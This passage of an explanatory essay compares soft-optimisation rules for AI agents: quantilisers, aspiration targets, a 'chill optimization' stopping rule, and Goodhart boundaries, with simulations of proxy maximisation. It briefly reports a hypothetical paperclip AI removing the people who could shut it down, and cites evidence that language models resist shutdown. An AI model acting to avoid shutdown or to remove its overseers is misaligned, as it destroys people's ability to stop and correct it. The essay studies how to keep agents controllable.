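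Under this rule, a mugger can lower the chance of being paid by promising more. Suppose an agent aims for an expected 5 happy days and has only two options, keeping a wallet worth 1 and accepting an offer that seems worth 100. In a simple version of the rule, it mixes the two so that the average is 5, so it pays with probability 4/99, or about 4%. If the mugger raises the offer until it seems worth a million, the probability falls to about 4 in a million. But a mugger who learns the target can make an offer that seems worth exactly 5, and the agent will accept it every time.

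An agent with a modest target can also be dangerous. One critic pointed out that an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still conclude that people could shut it down, and that removing them is the surest way to get the paperclips. This objection applies most clearly to an agent that tries to maximise its chance of success. An agent that only needs the expected number of paperclips to match its target has less reason to seek that certainty, though a hard target could still lead it to drastic plans.

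The same project built two simulations of what happens when an agent maximises a proxy. In one, an agent splits a household's budget between goods. The household's utility is the sum of each good's importance times the logarithm of the amount bought, so the best policy is to spend in proportion to importance. If two goods have importances of 3 and 6 and the agent estimates them at 0.2 and 1.2, it spends a seventh of the budget on the first good instead of a third. This is as bad for the household as losing 11% of its budget. If the agent spent only a millionth of the budget on the first good, it would be as bad as losing 98%.

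The researchers then ranked about 1,000 ways of spending the budget by the agent's estimates and averaged the results over many households. When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3, true utility rose all the way to the top of the ranking. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, it rose until about the 95th percentile and then dropped sharply, so the option at that point was better than the top one. Stopping short of the top therefore raises true utility when the proxy is bad but lowers it when the proxy is good.

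In the other simulation, a person ranked 20 examples, with slight mistakes, and the agent worked out a utility function from the ranking. The state it rated highest was among the best 10% in about a quarter of 100 runs, but among the worst 20% in about another quarter. The researchers call this worse than choosing at random, which would land in the worst 20% a fifth of the time. With only 100 runs, that difference could easily be chance. Both simulations study maximisers, so they give a reason to look for another rule but don't test whether an aspiration-based agent would do better.

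### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let the agent maximise it until true utility starts to fall. They then stop the agent, look for a better proxy and repeat. They only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse, not measure true utility. The rule may never reach the best outcome, and if things get worse from the start, it doesn't improve on the status quo.

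In his example of happiness and beauty, people keep nearly all the early gain if they stop the agent as soon as the decline begins. If they don't notice until beauty has dropped from 3 to 1, things are already worse than at the start.

Neth admits that it is hard to notice the decline in time, because some of what people value is difficult to measure and the effects of optimisation may be delayed. The cause of a decline is also hard to identify. A natural disaster could make things worse while the agent is doing good, and favourable events could hide the harm it does. The rule also assumes that people can switch the agent off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is easier to ensure that people can stop an AI than to construct an ideal proxy for every situation.

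The rule of stopping whenever things get worse is a poor guide to gambles. Pascal would stop only after losing his wallet, though he could at least refuse the next mugger. But an honest gamble with a 1% chance of success also looks like a failure 99 times in 100, so someone following the rule would nearly always abandon it, even if it was worth trying.

An agent could also stop before any decline is visible, if its designers know how far the proxy might be from the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures this distance as the angle between the two rewards, which is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. The paper tests a cautious stopping rule that doesn't require designers to observe the true reward, but does require them to know an upper limit on the angle beforehand.

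### The Goodhart boundary

The person who claimed that every proxy maximiser is misaligned preferred agents that stay within the Goodhart boundary, the limit of the situations in which a proxy can still be trusted. The same person suggested that this boundary might be where a trained model stops generalising correctly to new situations. There would be clear examples of the model doing what people intended inside the boundary, but its behaviour might change suddenly outside it.

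If people draw this boundary by listing the situations they have checked, the agent can do little that is new. A trained system could draw it instead, but the boundary would then be another learned function with errors of its own. Suppose a million plans include 1,000 terrible ones with very high scores, and the system correctly excludes 99.9% of those. One terrible plan is still inside the boundary, and an agent that maximises within it will choose that plan. A quantiliser within the same boundary would very probably choose a different one.

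Supporters of soft optimisation have a reason to think a boundary is easier to learn than human values. A system could become less certain as situations become less like its training data, which is a much simpler pattern than what people care about. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. By most measures, a teacher who enters the school office at night to steal an exam paper is very similar to one who goes in to fetch a coat.

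A natural boundary for Pascal would exclude probabilities far smaller than any that forecasters have been able to check. This would protect him from the mugger, but it would be a version of ignoring tiny probabilities, so it would also mishandle small risks that add up. And it might rule out sensible projects such as the search for asteroids, unless it made an exception for probabilities that people can work out from good data.

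### Trusted inputs

Each of these rules replaces trust in the proxy with trust in something else, which people can also get wrong.

| Rule | What people have to supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | A safe base distribution and a value for q | The base contains more harm than they thought |
| Soft optimisation | A limit on the proxy's average error | The limit does not hold in new situations |
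| Aspiration | A target and a way to choose among plans that meet it | A harmful plan appears to meet the target |
| Stopping rule | A sign that true utility is falling | The sign comes too late or has another cause |
| Goodhart boundary | A test of which situations are familiar | A dangerous option passes the test |

These inputs are proxies too, but some mistakes in them do more harm than others. If trusted people pay muggers once in 200 actions rather than once in 1,000, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 pays at most 1 time in 20 rather than 1 in 100, so the harm grows in proportion to the mistake. Likewise, if designers choose q at 2.6% because they think the average overrating is 0.01, and it is really 0.05, their guaranteed true utility falls from 1.94 to 0.40, which is still better than nothing. A mistake in a Goodhart boundary can do much more harm if the agent maximises inside it, because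 the agent's search then leads it to the gaps in the boundary.

### Whether these agents still maximise something

Any agent can easily be described as a maximiser. For example, a quantiliser maximises expected utility if following its procedure, including the random draw, has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0. This description is true but does not explain what the agent will do.

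A quantiliser is safe because of how often it takes each action, and a utility function over outcomes cannot guarantee those frequencies. The expected utility of a random mixture of options is an average of their expected utilities, so it is never higher than that of the best option. An expected utility maximiser is therefore willing to randomise only between options it considers equally good. Suppose it gives a utility of 1 to every plan in the top tenth and 0 to the rest. It may choose among the top plans at random, but if stealing the exam paper is one of them, it may also do that every time.

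Taylor's game describes a quantiliser more informatively, as maximising the true utility it can guarantee against the worst possible error. But one reader of the soft optimisation proposal observed that almost every way of restraining an optimiser, including KL penalties, is the best response to some worst case. The game is therefore a reason to use quantilisers only if real proxies have the kind of error it assumes.

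An agent can also be cautious while fully maximising expected utility. The participant in the Forethought discussion favours risk-averse AIs, whose utility rises more and more slowly as they gain resources. These AIs still maximise expected utility, so their safety depends on having a suitable utility function.

The scope of the original claim therefore depends on what counts as maximising. If an agent can count as a maximiser by assigning the highest utility to following a procedure, then one that follows a quantiliser's procedure with q = 1 is a maximiser that behaves just like the people it imitates. If those people behave tolerably, the claim that every maximiser is catastrophically misaligned would be false. If a maximiser must instead seek the outcome with the highest proxy score, a quantiliser isn't one, and the claim doesn't apply to it.
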